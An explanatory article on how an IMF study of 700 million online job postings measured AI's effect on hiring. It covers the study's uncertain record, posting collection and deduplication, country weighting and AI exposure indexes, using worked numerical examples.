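# How the IMF used 700 million online job postings to measure AI's effect on hiring

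## What the IMF study measured and the terms it uses

Online job postings are job advertisements that employers publish on their own websites or on job boards. Economists collect millions of them because each one usually records an employer looking for a particular kind of worker at a particular time. Since generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request) came into wide use, many economists have used postings to study whether employers are seeking fewer workers in occupations whose work AI can do or help with.

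In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in financial trouble, released a study of more than 700 million online job postings from 110 economies. The IMF uses "economy" to mean a country, or a territory with its own statistics, such as Hong Kong. The study mainly found that hiring fell in occupations highly exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones.

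A relative decline is a gap between two groups of occupations, and it can't be converted into a number of lost jobs without further information. Suppose postings for exposed occupations rise from 100 to 108 while postings for all other occupations rise from 100 to 120. That is a relative decline of 10 percent, because 108 is 90 percent of 120, even though employers are advertising more exposed jobs than before. The same 10 percent decline could also occur in a slump, when postings for both groups fall.

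### What is on record about the study

Accessible sources do not give the study's title, authors, IMF series, exact release date, months covered or the size of the decline. They also omit the supplier of the postings, the method for removing duplicates, the index of AI exposure, the regression and the date chosen to divide "before" from "after". The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the hub for its work on the subject, does not list the study among its selected publications. The fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), cited other IMF work on employer demand that month in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, but not this study. A full paper may well exist, but until it is found, the headline deserves less weight than 700 million postings would suggest. The outline of the method (pooling the postings, sorting occupations by exposure and comparing the groups) is an inference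 from the headline.

The study of 700 million postings is easy to confuse with other, much better documented work from the same months. On October 15, 2026, during its annual meetings in Bangkok, the IMF published a regional outlook for Asia and the Pacific with a chapter on AI and labor markets. According to *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* (Lee, 2026), a Korean account of the chapter, IMF staff used monthly data up to April 2026 on about 40 million postings from 19 Asian economies. They compared more and less exposed occupations within the same country, industry and month, and found a relative decline of nearly 10 percent.

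At the Bangkok meetings, Divya Kirti, a senior economist in the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, mentioned a fall of about 10 percent in hiring demand. Liu (2026), in *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*, reported the figure for the Chinese news agency Xinhua without naming a region, so a reader could easily take it for a worldwide one. It is almost certainly the 10 percent estimate for Asia, given Kirti's department and the matching number.

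The 40 million postings may not be the Asian part of the 700 million. The smaller data set averages about 2 million postings per economy and the larger one more than 6 million, but this difference doesn't show whether one is part of the other, because a few large countries could supply most of the larger set. The two sets might come from different vendors, cover different years or handle duplicates differently. They might also overlap heavily.

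*Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, a January 2026 IMF staff note by Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, is less closely related in subject. It looks mainly at which new skills employers ask for, not at whether they advertise fewer jobs. A Georgia State University study has a similarly global reach. It covers 77.8 million postings across 186 countries from 2021 to 2025, according to *Generative AI and Firm Hiring Demand* (2026), a page from LinkUp, which sells job-posting data. That is more countries than the IMF covered, but about a ninth of the postings.

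### A translator leaves

Labor economists use half a dozen words that ordinary speech treats as near-synonyms. A small case keeps them apart.

An export firm has four translators. In March one of them resigns. This is a *separation*, which means a worker leaving an employer, whether by quitting, retiring or being dismissed. The firm's *employment* of translators, the number working there at a given moment, drops from four to three. The firm starts looking for a replacement, so it now has a *vacancy*, a position it is actively trying to fill. It advertises the job on its website, and two job boards copy the advertisement, so there are three *postings* for one vacancy. In June a new translator starts work, which is a *hire*, and employment returns to four.

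If the manager instead fills the position with a friend of a colleague without advertising it, there is a vacancy and a hire but no posting, so a count of postings would miss both. If the three remaining translators start using AI tools and the manager decides that three are enough, there is no vacancy, posting or hire. Employment has fallen by one, although nobody has lost a job against their will. Studies of postings are best suited to detecting this last case.

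The fourth translator could also decide not to resign because the job market is weak and she hears that nobody else is recruiting. Again there is no posting, but this time employment hasn't changed and AI had nothing to do with it. You can't tell the two cases apart from the advertisements alone.

Behind this lies a piece of bookkeeping. Employment is a stock, like the water in a bath, while hires and separations are flows counted over a period:

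employment at the end = employment at the start + hires − separations

According to an IMF article republished by the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY), US employment outside farming is roughly 160 million, with about 60 million hires and 60 million separations every year. If hires fell by a tenth and separations didn't change, employment would be 6 million lower after a year, a drop of just under 4 percent. If workers responded to the weaker hiring by staying in their jobs, and separations also fell by a tenth, employment wouldn't change. A 10 percent fall in hiring is therefore consistent with anything from a serious loss of jobs to none, depending on what happens to separations.

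Economists use these words loosely. Jaumotte and colleagues estimate that roughly a tenth of *vacancies* in advanced economies call for one or more new skills; Georgieva (2026), in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*, gives the same statistic for job *postings*. For the Asian chapter, she refers to "employer demand" and Kirti to "hiring demand", but the IMF staff counted advertisements. The headline of the 700-million study has the same problem. "Hiring fell" should read "postings fell", because the study did not measure hires, though they probably fell as a result.

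### What a high exposure score means

An *occupation* is a category in a standard classification that groups jobs with similar tasks, so "translator", "Spanish interpreter" and perhaps "localization editor" share one code. *AI exposure* is a score for how far AI could perform or assist the tasks or abilities that an occupation requires. In studies like these, each occupation has one score regardless of the person or firm, so a translator whose employer bans AI gets the same score as one who uses it all day.

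A high exposure score doesn't mean that a job is disappearing, because the score covers work that AI can "perform or assist" and does not separate the two. Georgieva reports in her October essay that roughly 40 percent of jobs globally, and about 60 percent in advanced economies, are exposed to AI, but that there is so far "no apparent impact on the job market".

In a working paper, IMF researchers Pizzinelli and Tavares (2023) and their co-authors added a second score, complementarity, which is meant to measure how likely AI is to assist workers in an occupation instead of replacing them. According to slides by IMF staff, the score depends on the social, ethical and physical setting of the work and the level of skill it requires, which they call "shielding factors". Clerical workers have high exposure and little shielding, so the staff see a higher risk of displacement for them. Judges also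 spend their days reading and writing, which AI does well, but they have more shielding because few societies would let software sentence people.

Rich countries have more exposed workers because more of their people are professionals and managers. Pizzinelli and Tavares found that the differences between countries were smaller once they accounted for complementarity, the second score. Within countries, the highest earners were more likely to work in occupations that combine high exposure with high potential for assistance.

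A group labeled "highly exposed" can include both clerks and judges, so the average decline in the group's job postings may hide a steep fall for one occupation and growth for another.

### Why economists count advertisements

Some economists measure employment directly, using payroll records, which cover actual workers and include their ages, unlike job postings. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady.

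ADP's payroll data in that study cover American workers, and no comparable company holds the payrolls of 110 economies. Most countries have household surveys, but these are often too small to track a single occupation from month to month, and in poorer countries they can arrive years late. Job postings may be the only realistic source for a worldwide comparison, because they are public, exist wherever employers recruit online, and can be gathered in much the same way across countries.

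Job postings are also detailed. An advertisement usually gives a job title, a place, an employer and a list of required skills, so it can show both whether a firm wants a translator and whether it wants one who can work with AI. Coverage is wide in the United States. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses data from Lightcast, which gathers listings from company career pages, national and local job boards, and aggregator sites.

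The third argument usually made for postings is speed, but their advantage lies more in catching an employer's decision early than in quick publication. A firm that decides not to replace its translator stops advertising at once, while its headcount falls gradually over years. Postings appear the day an employer publishes them, but assembling the data takes time. The IMF's Asian chapter came out in October with postings up to April, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in November 2025 with payroll data through September.

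### Why November 2022

To attribute a fall in job postings to AI, economists compare postings before and after a given date, usually November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper on American postings by Liu, Wang and Yu, treats the release as an "exogenous shock", meaning an event that came from outside the labor market. Employers did not cause it, and few had adjusted their recruiting in advance. If postings for occupations more and less exposed to AI followed similar trends until the release and diverged afterwards, AI is the obvious candidate to explain the difference.

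People's behavior also changed after that date. A Federal Reserve note, *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026), cites an August 2025 survey in which more than half of the US working-age population had used generative AI.

The choice of date sets the zero point of the measurement. The New York Fed economists set the difference between exposed and less exposed occupations to zero in the third quarter of 2022, the last before the release, and plotted all other quarters relative to it in Liberty Street Economics. They found that overall hiring had slowed since then, with little sign of a distinct decline due to AI.

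November 2022 marks the end of a period that economists hope was untouched by generative AI, not necessarily the start of AI's effect on hiring. That effect, if there is one, can come much later. In the Asian data, Lee reports that the two groups moved almost together before the release and that the exposed group fell behind only in 2024 and 2025. It is also doubtful that the earlier period was untouched for some occupations, since translators had already been competing with machine translation for years.

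Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that in AI-exposed occupations, postings for junior staff fell considerably more than postings for senior staff after ChatGPT came out. But the gap had already opened in 2021–22, during the recovery from the pandemic, and showed no break at the release. Differences in how suitable occupations were for remote work explained what a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to ChatGPT. This finding concerns the split between junior and senior postings, not the total number, but it shows that comparing averages before and after a chosen date can produce an apparent effect if the analyst doesn't check when the trends began to diverge.

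### From an advertisement to a conclusion

Suppose the export firm does advertise for its translator. Researchers doing this kind of study have to process the advertisement in several steps, and a mistake in one step affects all the later ones.

1. Analysts collect the posting, recognize the copies on the two job boards as the same advertisement, and keep one.
2. They assign it to an occupation from its title and text. "Translator" is easy. "Language specialist, customer success" is not.
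3. They attach the exposure score of that occupation.
4. They count postings by occupation, country and month, and measure how the gap between more and less exposed occupations has changed since the dividing date.
5. They look for other things that could have opened the gap, such as higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom.
6. They argue from fewer postings to fewer hires, and from fewer hires to fewer people in work. For this they need to know how many vacancies firms fill without advertising and how many workers are leaving, and the advertisements contain neither number.

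## Collecting and cleaning postings from 110 economies

The supplier, years and list of economies behind the IMF's 700 million postings are all missing from the record. The best clue to their purpose is an October 2026 article on Divya Kirti's talk in Bangkok by bangkokbiznews, a Thai news site. According to the article, the IMF used the postings to sort the AI skills that employers ask for into three groups, from general familiarity with AI to connecting it with a company's own data. The article reports the fall of about 10 percent in hiring demand earlier, without giving the number of postings behind that figure.

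The two numbers may therefore come from different analyses. An analyst can study which skills employers want using any readable advertisement from any month, but measuring a decline since 2022 requires an unbroken monthly series for each country that starts well before ChatGPT, and many countries won't have one. IMF staff could have identified skills from 700 million postings and estimated the decline from a much smaller set, such as the 40 million Asian postings that Lee describes. This is a guess, but if it is right, a headline that pairs 700 million postings with a fall in hiring gives the wrong sample size for the fall.

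Lightcast is the best guess for the supplier of the postings, perhaps in combination with others. Economists in this field often get their postings from Lightcast, Indeed or LinkUp. Indeed runs job sites in about 60 countries, too few for 110 economies. The Georgia State University study on LinkUp's page covers enough countries but has far too few postings. Lightcast has enough postings, since Liu, Wang and Yu used 285 million of them for the United States alone.

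The IMF's 700 million postings are far from all the job advertisements in the world. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) draws on 750 million from China alone. The IMF has 40 million postings from 19 Asian economies, about a twentieth of that number, so its data either exclude China or include only a small fraction of Chinese job ads.

### What a crawler brings back

Suppliers collect postings with crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages on a schedule and copy their contents. Job boards are easy to crawl because one site holds thousands of advertisements in the same layout. Company sites are harder because there are so many of them, but many large employers rent their careers pages from the same few software firms, so a crawler that can read one of these pages can read thousands.

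The supplier's software then has to extract at least the job title, employer, place and date from each page, and any of these can go wrong. Recruitment agencies often leave out the client's name, which matters to anyone studying particular companies. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) relates firms' exposure to AI agents to their recruiting, using about 18 percent of Lightcast's postings. The analysis seems to require a share price, so much of the rest presumably came from employers without one, but postings that don't name the employer would drop out too. Locations are a problem because an employer may list one remote job separately in thirty cities to reach candidates in all of them.

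Dates cause the most trouble for a study of change over time. Many job boards let employers refresh an old advertisement, which moves it to the top of the list with a new date. Suppliers can get around this by recording the day their crawler first found the page. But when the crawler starts covering a new site, every advertisement already there seems to have been posted that day.

### Duplicates

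Aggregators copy listings from other sites, so one job advertisement may appear on four sites within a week. If it stays on all four for two months, an analyst can count that one opening as between one and eight postings. The count depends on whether she merges the copies and whether she counts *new* postings (those that first appeared in a given month) or *active* ones (those online during the month).

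| Total over the two months | Copies kept | Copies merged |
|---|---|---|
| Active postings | 8 | 2 |
| New postings | 4 | 1 |

Deciding which postings to merge takes judgment. A typical rule treats two postings as copies if the title, employer and place match and the text is nearly the same. A strict rule misses copies that an agency has reworded, while a loose one merges separate openings, such as the twenty almost identical advertisements a hospital may publish when it wants twenty nurses. The analyst also has to set a time limit for matches, because when the export firm's translator job reappears after three months with the same text, the firm may never have filled it, or the new translator may already have left.

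Duplicate postings distort the measured relative decline if the number of copies per opening changes differently in the two groups of occupations after ChatGPT's release. Suppose 1,000 openings for programmers each appear on four sites, making 4,000 postings. A year later there are again 1,000 openings, but employers already have more applicants than they can handle and pay for fewer listings, so each opening appears on 3.6 sites on average and postings fall to 3,600. If nothing changed for other occupations, an analyst who kept the duplicates would report a relative decline of 10 percent, as large as the one in the IMF's Asian data, although employers want as many programmers as before.

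The choice between new and active postings can also produce a decline of this size. When recruiting is steady, the two have a simple relation:

active postings = new postings per month × average months online

If employers post 100 new advertisements a month and each stays up for 1.5 months, 150 are active at any time. In a weak job market, employers find someone sooner. If they take each advertisement down after 1.2 months, the active count falls by 20 percent, to 120, even though the number of new postings hasn't changed. The active count can also rise without more new postings if employers leave up advertisements they don't intend to fill.

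New postings are therefore closer to what the IMF headline describes, which is a change in employers' decisions to recruit. Active postings are closer to an official vacancy count, so they are easier to check. It isn't known which of the two the IMF used.

### What the suppliers collect

Lightcast, Indeed and LinkUp differ mainly in where they look, and so in which mistakes their customers have to worry about.

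| Supplier | Where the postings come from | Main weakness for measuring change |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcast | Company pages, job boards and aggregators | Many copies to merge, and a changing list of websites |
| Indeed | Its own job sites, which carry employers' advertisements and listings gathered from elsewhere | Results depend on how popular Indeed is in each country |
| LinkUp | Employers' own websites | No employers without a careers page |

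Many researchers choose Lightcast for its breadth. Liu and colleagues call their Lightcast data, which run from the start of 2018 to the middle of 2025, the "near-universe" of online postings in the United States. Lightcast also provides the full text of each advertisement. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* uses this text to sort postings by seniority, required experience and whether the employer expected the worker to use AI tools. But customers depend on Lightcast's rules for merging duplicate postings, which are hard to inspect from outside.

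LinkUp mostly avoids duplicates by collecting postings from employers' own websites. These postings are also more likely to be current, since the employer has to take each one down only once. But a small restaurant with no careers page can't appear in the data, and neither can most jobs advertised only through an agency.

Indeed is a single platform, so its own records show when an advertisement went up and came down. According to *IMF談亞洲徵才*, a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026), the Asian Development Bank used about 6 million Indeed postings from 2019 to 2024 for a working paper on digital skills. The postings came from Australia, India, South Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore. Indeed is much more widely used in some of these markets than in others. South Koreans mostly look for work on local boards such as JobKorea and Saramin, so Indeed's Korean postings may lean toward foreign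 companies. An analyst who pools the six economies is therefore comparing different parts of each job market.

A global study could combine suppliers to fill such gaps, but that creates new duplicates because the same opening may appear in both Lightcast and LinkUp, with its title cleaned differently in each.

### When a website drops out

The set of websites changes often. Job boards close, merge, block the crawler, or change their layout so that it can't read them, and suppliers add other sites. Each of these events changes the number of postings collected, even when employers' hiring plans stay the same.

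Losing a site can make exposed postings appear to decline relative to others, depending on which jobs the site carried. A country might have two job boards, a general one with 600 postings for exposed occupations and 900 for all others, and a smaller one for technology workers with 100 postings, all for exposed occupations. If the technology board blocks the crawler, exposed postings fall from 700 to 600, or by 14 percent, while the others stay at 900. If the country instead lost a site with 70 exposed postings and 90 others, both groups would shrink by 10 percent and the comparison wouldn't change.

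The IMF's Asian chapter compares occupations within the same country, industry and month, which therefore protects against some of these losses. When a site with an ordinary mix of jobs disappears, postings for both groups of occupations fall together and the gap between them doesn't change. Comparing within an industry also helps if the lost board served only that industry. It doesn't help if the board served only one kind of occupation, such as programmers or translators.

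After 2022, many websites tightened their rules against crawlers because AI companies were copying their pages to train models. If job boards for technology workers did so earlier or more often than other boards, the number of postings collected for occupations exposed to AI would have fallen after ChatGPT's release even if hiring had not changed. I know of no evidence that this happened on a large scale, and good data suppliers often negotiate access or find the same advertisement elsewhere.

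The usual remedy is to keep only the websites that the supplier covered throughout the period. This removes sudden jumps, but when employers move from an old job board to a newer one, the old board's decline looks like a decline in recruiting. An analyst can also use a fixed list of employers, but this leaves out every company founded later. The most convincing approach is to run the comparison both ways and see whether the answer changes. This requires knowing which site each posting came from, which not every supplier provides.

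### Employers who don't advertise online

Much of the world's hiring leaves no record online. Lee lists informal work, small workplaces and hiring through acquaintances as gaps in the IMF's Asian data. 林 reports that the Asian Development Bank's researchers gave a similar warning about their own data, because online postings more readily capture formal, urban and more digital employers.

These gaps are much wider in poor countries. The International Labour Organization estimates that informal jobs, which lack legal or social protection, make up about nine-tenths of employment in low-income countries and less than a fifth in rich ones. Farm laborers and market traders in poor countries almost never get work through a website. The jobs advertised online tend to be in banks, telecommunications companies, large hotels and outsourcing firms in the biggest cities, and many are office jobs with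 high exposure to AI. Even a real decline in these postings may therefore affect only a small part of a country's workforce.

It also makes differences between countries hard to interpret. AI's measured effect has so far been small in the poorer Asian economies, and Lee points out that this could be because AI has spread less there or because the postings capture less of the labor market. So the poorer economies may be where the richer ones were in 2023, or AI may already be affecting hiring there without the postings showing it.

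While a constant gap between online postings and all recruiting only limits how far a result applies, a closing gap can make relative demand appear to change when it hasn't. For example, employers in a country might recruit for 1,000 less exposed jobs every month, such as drivers, cleaners and cooks, and advertise 40 percent of them online. If cheap smartphones spread and that share rises to 44 percent after two years, the postings rise from 400 to 440. Recruiting for office jobs, which are more exposed, was already online and stays at 800 postings. Postings for the exposed group have then fallen 9 percent relative to the less exposed group, although employers want to hire the same number of people as before.

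This seems to be the most serious collection problem for a study of 110 economies. It biases the results toward the IMF's finding, is likely to be strongest in the countries with the least other data, and is not removed by comparing occupations within a country and month. However, it should produce a slow drift that is visible before ChatGPT's release. In the Asian data, the two groups moved almost together until the release, which is evidence against this bias there. There is no comparable evidence for the other economies in the larger study.

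### Checking postings against official numbers

Analysts can check job postings against official vacancy data where a statistical office surveys employers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys a sample of employers every month in its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey. The survey counts positions open on the last business day of the month for which the employer is actively recruiting from outside the organization, whether or not it has advertised them. The European Union's statistical office publishes vacancy numbers for its members every quarter.

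An analyst would compare these with active postings to check whether both series rise and fall together and whether each industry's share is similar in both. A steady gap between their levels is less worrying than a growing one.

Liu and colleagues used 285 million US postings covering seven and a half years, or about 38 million a year. American employers make about 60 million hires a year, so by this crude measure even the "near-universe" of online postings contains only about 63 postings for every 100 hires. Some of the gap doesn't reflect missing data, since one posting can lead to several hires. The rest is hiring that the postings miss, even though US coverage is probably among the best in the world.

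A study of AI exposure needs data by occupation, which vacancy surveys rarely provide, so analysts usually use employment shares from household or employer surveys instead. If computer jobs make up 12 percent of postings but only 4 percent of employment, for example, they are overrepresented by a factor of three, and the analyst can weight each of these postings by one third. In American data, computer and professional jobs tend to be overrepresented online, while construction and restaurant jobs are underrepresented.

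This correction is rough. Restaurants constantly lose and replace workers, so their share of vacancies should be larger than their share of employment, and forcing the two to match introduces a new error. Weighting also can't make up for an occupation with no postings, and weights based on a single year don't correct for coverage that changes from year to year.

Few poor countries run regular vacancy surveys, so for many of the 110 economies the IMF would have had only employment shares to check the postings against, some of them years old. This makes coverage easiest to verify in the countries where it is already good.

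### Adding up the countries

After cleaning the postings, researchers have to decide how much weight to give each country. This decision can matter more than anything discussed so far because some countries have far more data than others.

Here is an invented example with the same totals as the IMF study. One large country supplies 500 million postings and has a relative decline of 12 percent. The other 109 economies supply 200 million between them, and each has a decline of 2 percent. If every posting counts equally, the average is

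(500 × 12 + 200 × 2) ÷ 700 ≈ 9.1 percent

If every economy counts equally, it is

(1 × 12 + 109 × 2) ÷ 110 ≈ 2.1 percent

Both figures are correct averages of the same data. The average across postings is 9 percent, and the average across economies is 2 percent. An average across workers would weight each economy by its employment. If the large country had a tenth of the workers in the 110 economies, that average would be 3 percent.

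The real pool's balance across countries depends on the supplier. If it contained the same 285 million American postings that the World Bank paper used, the United States would make up 41 percent of it. If the decline were 12 percent there and 2 percent everywhere else, weighting by postings would give an average decline of about 6 percent. A pool with most of China's postings would tilt toward China in the same way.

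Economists usually put all the countries' data into one regression, where the weighting is easy to overlook. Each row is typically a cell, such as the number of postings for accountants in Kenya in May 2024. Unless the economist adds weights, a cell with twelve postings counts as much as one with twelve thousand. Countries with more occupations and more months in the data then get more influence, so the result matches neither of the two averages above. Small cells are also noisy. A fall from twelve postings to nine is a 25 percent decline, but it may only mean that three employers recruited a month later.

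There is no record of how the IMF weighted the 110 economies. Without that information, a result from a single regression would be hard to interpret. The large number of postings doesn't solve this problem, because 500 million postings from one country still describe one labor market. For someone with access to the data, the simplest test would be to leave out the largest country and estimate the decline again. In the example above, this would lower the posting-weighted figure from 9 percent to 2 percent.

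## Assigning occupations and scoring their exposure to AI

Before a cleaned posting can enter the comparison, it needs an occupation and a score for how exposed that occupation is to AI. The supplier of the postings usually uses software to assign the occupation. Economists then look up the occupation's score in an existing exposure index. There are several indexes, and their scores differ even for ordinary jobs such as paralegal.

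### From a job title to a code

Every occupation code comes from a standard list. The United States uses the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), whose 2018 edition has 867 detailed occupations. To compare countries, economists mostly use the International Labour Organization's ISCO-08, which has 436.

Coding software typically starts with the job title. It removes words that don't describe the work, such as the city or "urgent", and looks up the rest in a dictionary of known titles. "Court translator, Lyon, immediate start" becomes "court translator", which is listed under the code for translators and interpreters. But many titles are missing from the dictionary or have several meanings. An "associate" can be a lawyer, a shop assistant or a junior banker, so the software also has to use the rest of the advertisement. If it was trained on hand-coded advertisements, it may associate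 "litigation" with lawyers and "cash register" with shop assistants. Newer programs use a language model to compare the advertisement with the official description of each occupation and pick the closest match.

The software often can't assign an occupation with certainty. It might give "Language specialist, customer success" a 55 percent chance of being a customer service job and a 45 percent chance of being a translator's job. If the supplier keeps only the likelier code, the data don't record that uncertainty. Because the postings come from 110 economies, the software also has to work in dozens of languages, and it probably makes more mistakes in those with few hand-coded examples.

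Most exposure indexes use American occupations because they draw on O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. O\*NET describes the tasks, abilities and working conditions of nearly 1,000 occupations, largely from surveys. To use the indexes abroad, analysts need a crosswalk, a table that matches one system's occupation codes to another's. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), the IMF paper that introduced the complementarity score, converted O\*NET's eight-digit codes to six-digit SOC codes and then to four-digit ISCO codes.

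American occupation codes often don't match ISCO codes one to one. The American system separates ordinary judges from administrative law judges, while ISCO has one code for judges, so an analyst has to average two scores. Conversely, American "customer service representatives" correspond to several ISCO codes, including call-center clerks and inquiry-desk clerks. Both kinds of clerk then get the same score, although only inquiry-desk clerks have to be physically present.

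Some postings have no score. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* uses three occupational exposure measures. Its figures imply that an average firm had about 314 postings a month with a score for exposure to GPT models, but only about 257 with a score from the economist Michael Webb's index, which compares the text of AI patents with descriptions of tasks. The choice of measure can therefore change which jobs are studied.

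### What coding errors do to the gap

Coding errors usually make the gap between more and less exposed occupations look smaller than it is. Suppose postings for exposed occupations fall by 10 percent and postings for the others don't change. If 15 percent of the postings coded as exposed really belong to other occupations, the exposed group appears to fall by only 8.5 percent. If 5 percent of the postings in the other group are really exposed ones, that group appears to fall by 0.5 percent. The measured gap is 8 percentage points instead of 10. In general,

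measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

where a is the share of wrongly coded postings in the exposed group and b is the share in the other group. With enough errors the gap vanishes, because both groups become the same mixture.

This strengthens a finding of decline, since random errors alone would make the true decline larger than the reported one. But the formula only works if the errors are unrelated to how postings change over time, and they might not be. For example, employers might start to rename copywriting jobs "AI content specialist" in 2023, and software trained on older advertisements might be unable to code the new title. If a tenth of copywriting jobs have the new name and the analyst drops uncoded postings, copywriting would appear to decline by 10 percent even though recruiting hadn't changed. A supplier can cause a similar break in the data by updating its software without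 recoding older postings.

Employers may also redefine an occupation. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, studied how ChatGPT's release changed hiring standards for entry-level software jobs in the United States. They found that junior developer vacancies fell 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones, with no such decline in mechanical engineering. A change in standards can produce nearly this large a decline by itself. If there are equal numbers of junior and senior advertisements, and employers rewrite 7 of every 100 junior ones to ask for more experience, junior advertisements fall 13 percent relative to senior ones (93 ÷ 107 ≈ 0.87), while the total stays the same. A study that uses one code for all software developers could still measure how many developers firms want, but it would miss this shift from junior to senior.

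### Scoring abilities

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published one of the most widely used indexes in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. Their *AI occupational exposure* index (AIOE) starts from 52 human abilities in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning, and ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition. Crowd workers judged how closely each application relates to each ability. Pizzinelli and colleagues report that oral comprehension scores 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. An ability's exposure to AI, A, is the sum of its ten scores.

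An occupation's score is then a weighted average over its abilities:

AIOE = Σ (A × L × I) ÷ Σ (L × I)

Here L is the ability's prevalence in the occupation, I is its importance there, and Σ sums over all 52 abilities. In a simplified example with only two abilities, oral comprehension has an A of 5 and manual dexterity an A of 2. A telemarketer needs mostly oral comprehension, so oral comprehension gets a weight (L × I) of 16 and dexterity a weight of 4. The telemarketer's score is (5 × 16 + 2 × 4) ÷ 20 = 4.4. A surgeon needs both abilities equally and scores 3.5.

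The index can only rank occupations. A score of 4.4 doesn't mean that AI can do 44 percent of the job, and there is no natural point at which an occupation becomes "exposed". The crowd workers also judged how closely an AI application and an ability are related, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether AI has the ability.

### Adding complementarity

The AIOE gives lawyers and telemarketers similar scores because both work mostly with language. To separate them, Pizzinelli and colleagues built the complementarity score, θ (theta), from 11 O\*NET measures of working conditions and one of education and training, grouped into six components. The scores in the table are invented, but as in the paper, judges are above the median for complementarity and telemarketers are well below it.

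| Component | What raises the score | Judge | Telemarketer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face contact, public speaking | 80 | 45 |
| Responsibility | Responsibility for outcomes and for others' health | 60 | 40 |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work, closeness to other people | 35 | 35 |
| Criticality | Serious errors, free and frequent decisions | 75 | 50 |
| Routine | Little automation so far, unstructured work | 70 | 60 |
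| Skills | Long education and training | 100 | 40 |
| **Average ÷ 100 (θ)** | | **0.70** | **0.45** |

They then used θ to reduce the exposure score:

adjusted exposure = AIOE × (1 − (θ − θ_min))

Hand cutters and trimmers have the lowest θ (θ_min), 0.31, so their exposure stays the same. The median occupation has a θ of 0.58 and keeps 73 percent of its exposure. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons have the highest θ, 0.78, and keep 53 percent. An occupation can therefore rank below another after the adjustment even if its original exposure was almost twice as high.

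If the hypothetical judge has an AIOE of 6.3 and the telemarketer has 6.0, the judge is slightly more exposed before the adjustment. After it, the judge's score is 6.3 × 0.61 ≈ 3.8 and the telemarketer's is 6.0 × 0.86 ≈ 5.2, so the telemarketer is more exposed.

θ doesn't measure whether AI helps people work better. A construction worker scores higher for working outdoors, which makes the job harder to automate but doesn't give AI much to assist with. "Hard to replace" would be a more accurate name than "complementarity". Pizzinelli and colleagues chose the 11 working conditions by their own judgment and gave all six components equal weight. They tested the score by leaving out one component at a time and concluded that none had too much influence. They expect the score to become less relevant if people come to trust AI with more serious decisions.

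Workers in occupations with a high θ can still lose out. For example, a lawyer who can't use AI may find fewer jobs even if demand for lawyers grows.

### The measure behind the IMF's numbers

No accessible source names the index that the IMF used for its 700 million postings. For the Asian chapter, Lee cites Pizzinelli and colleagues and describes the index as a measure of how far AI can imitate the abilities an occupation requires.

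That description fits the original AIOE from Felten's team better than Pizzinelli and colleagues' adjusted version. Which version is used affects how to interpret the result of nearly 10 percent. The exposed group includes both judges and telemarketers under the original scores, but the adjusted scores would move many professionals down the ranking and leave a group made up largely of clerical workers.

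The same paper is the most likely source of the scores in the larger study. IMF staff already had its scores by ISCO occupation code, so they could use them in many countries. Jaumotte and colleagues were also still grouping occupations by exposure and complementarity in January 2026.

### Rating tasks

Abilities are a long way from what people do at work, so other researchers rate tasks. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked both people and the language model GPT-4 whether access to AI could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, describe the GPT-4 ratings as the dominant benchmark. Each task gets one of these labels:

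- E0: AI can't halve the time.
- E1: a general-purpose AI system can do it directly.
- E2: it would take additional software built around the AI.
- E3: it would take the ability to process images.

An E1 task scores 1, an E0 task scores 0, and an E2 or E3 task scores δ (delta), which Eloundou and colleagues set at one half. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance in the job. Researchers disagree about the weights. Eloundou and colleagues distinguished only between core and supplemental tasks, while Mouchel and colleagues estimated shares of working time from O\*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task.

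Suppose a judge spends 45 percent of the time reading filings and drafting opinions, which AI can speed up directly (E1), and the rest in hearings, where it can't help. The judge's score is 0.45. A telemarketer spends 20 percent of the time writing up calls (E1), 70 percent making calls, which AI could speed up only with software connecting it to the phone system (E2), and 10 percent on tasks AI can't help with. With δ at ½, the telemarketer's score is 0.20 + 0.70 × ½ = 0.55, higher than the judge's. If δ is 0, so that only direct exposure counts, the telemarketer's score drops to 0.20, below the judge's.

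The value of δ expresses how much credit to give for software that doesn't exist yet, so data can't settle it. Mouchel and colleagues counted the American workers in occupations that score above 0.5 on the GPT-4 benchmark, and the total rose from 5.5 million with δ at 0 to 36.2 million with δ at one half and 74.1 million with δ at 1.

### Counting actual use

All of these indexes are about what AI could do. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, built one from what people do with it. They matched anonymized Claude conversations and requests from other software to O\*NET tasks. As Mouchel and colleagues restate the formula, a task's score is

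score = α if there are at least 100 observations and the GPT-4 benchmark rates the task 0.5 or higher; otherwise 0

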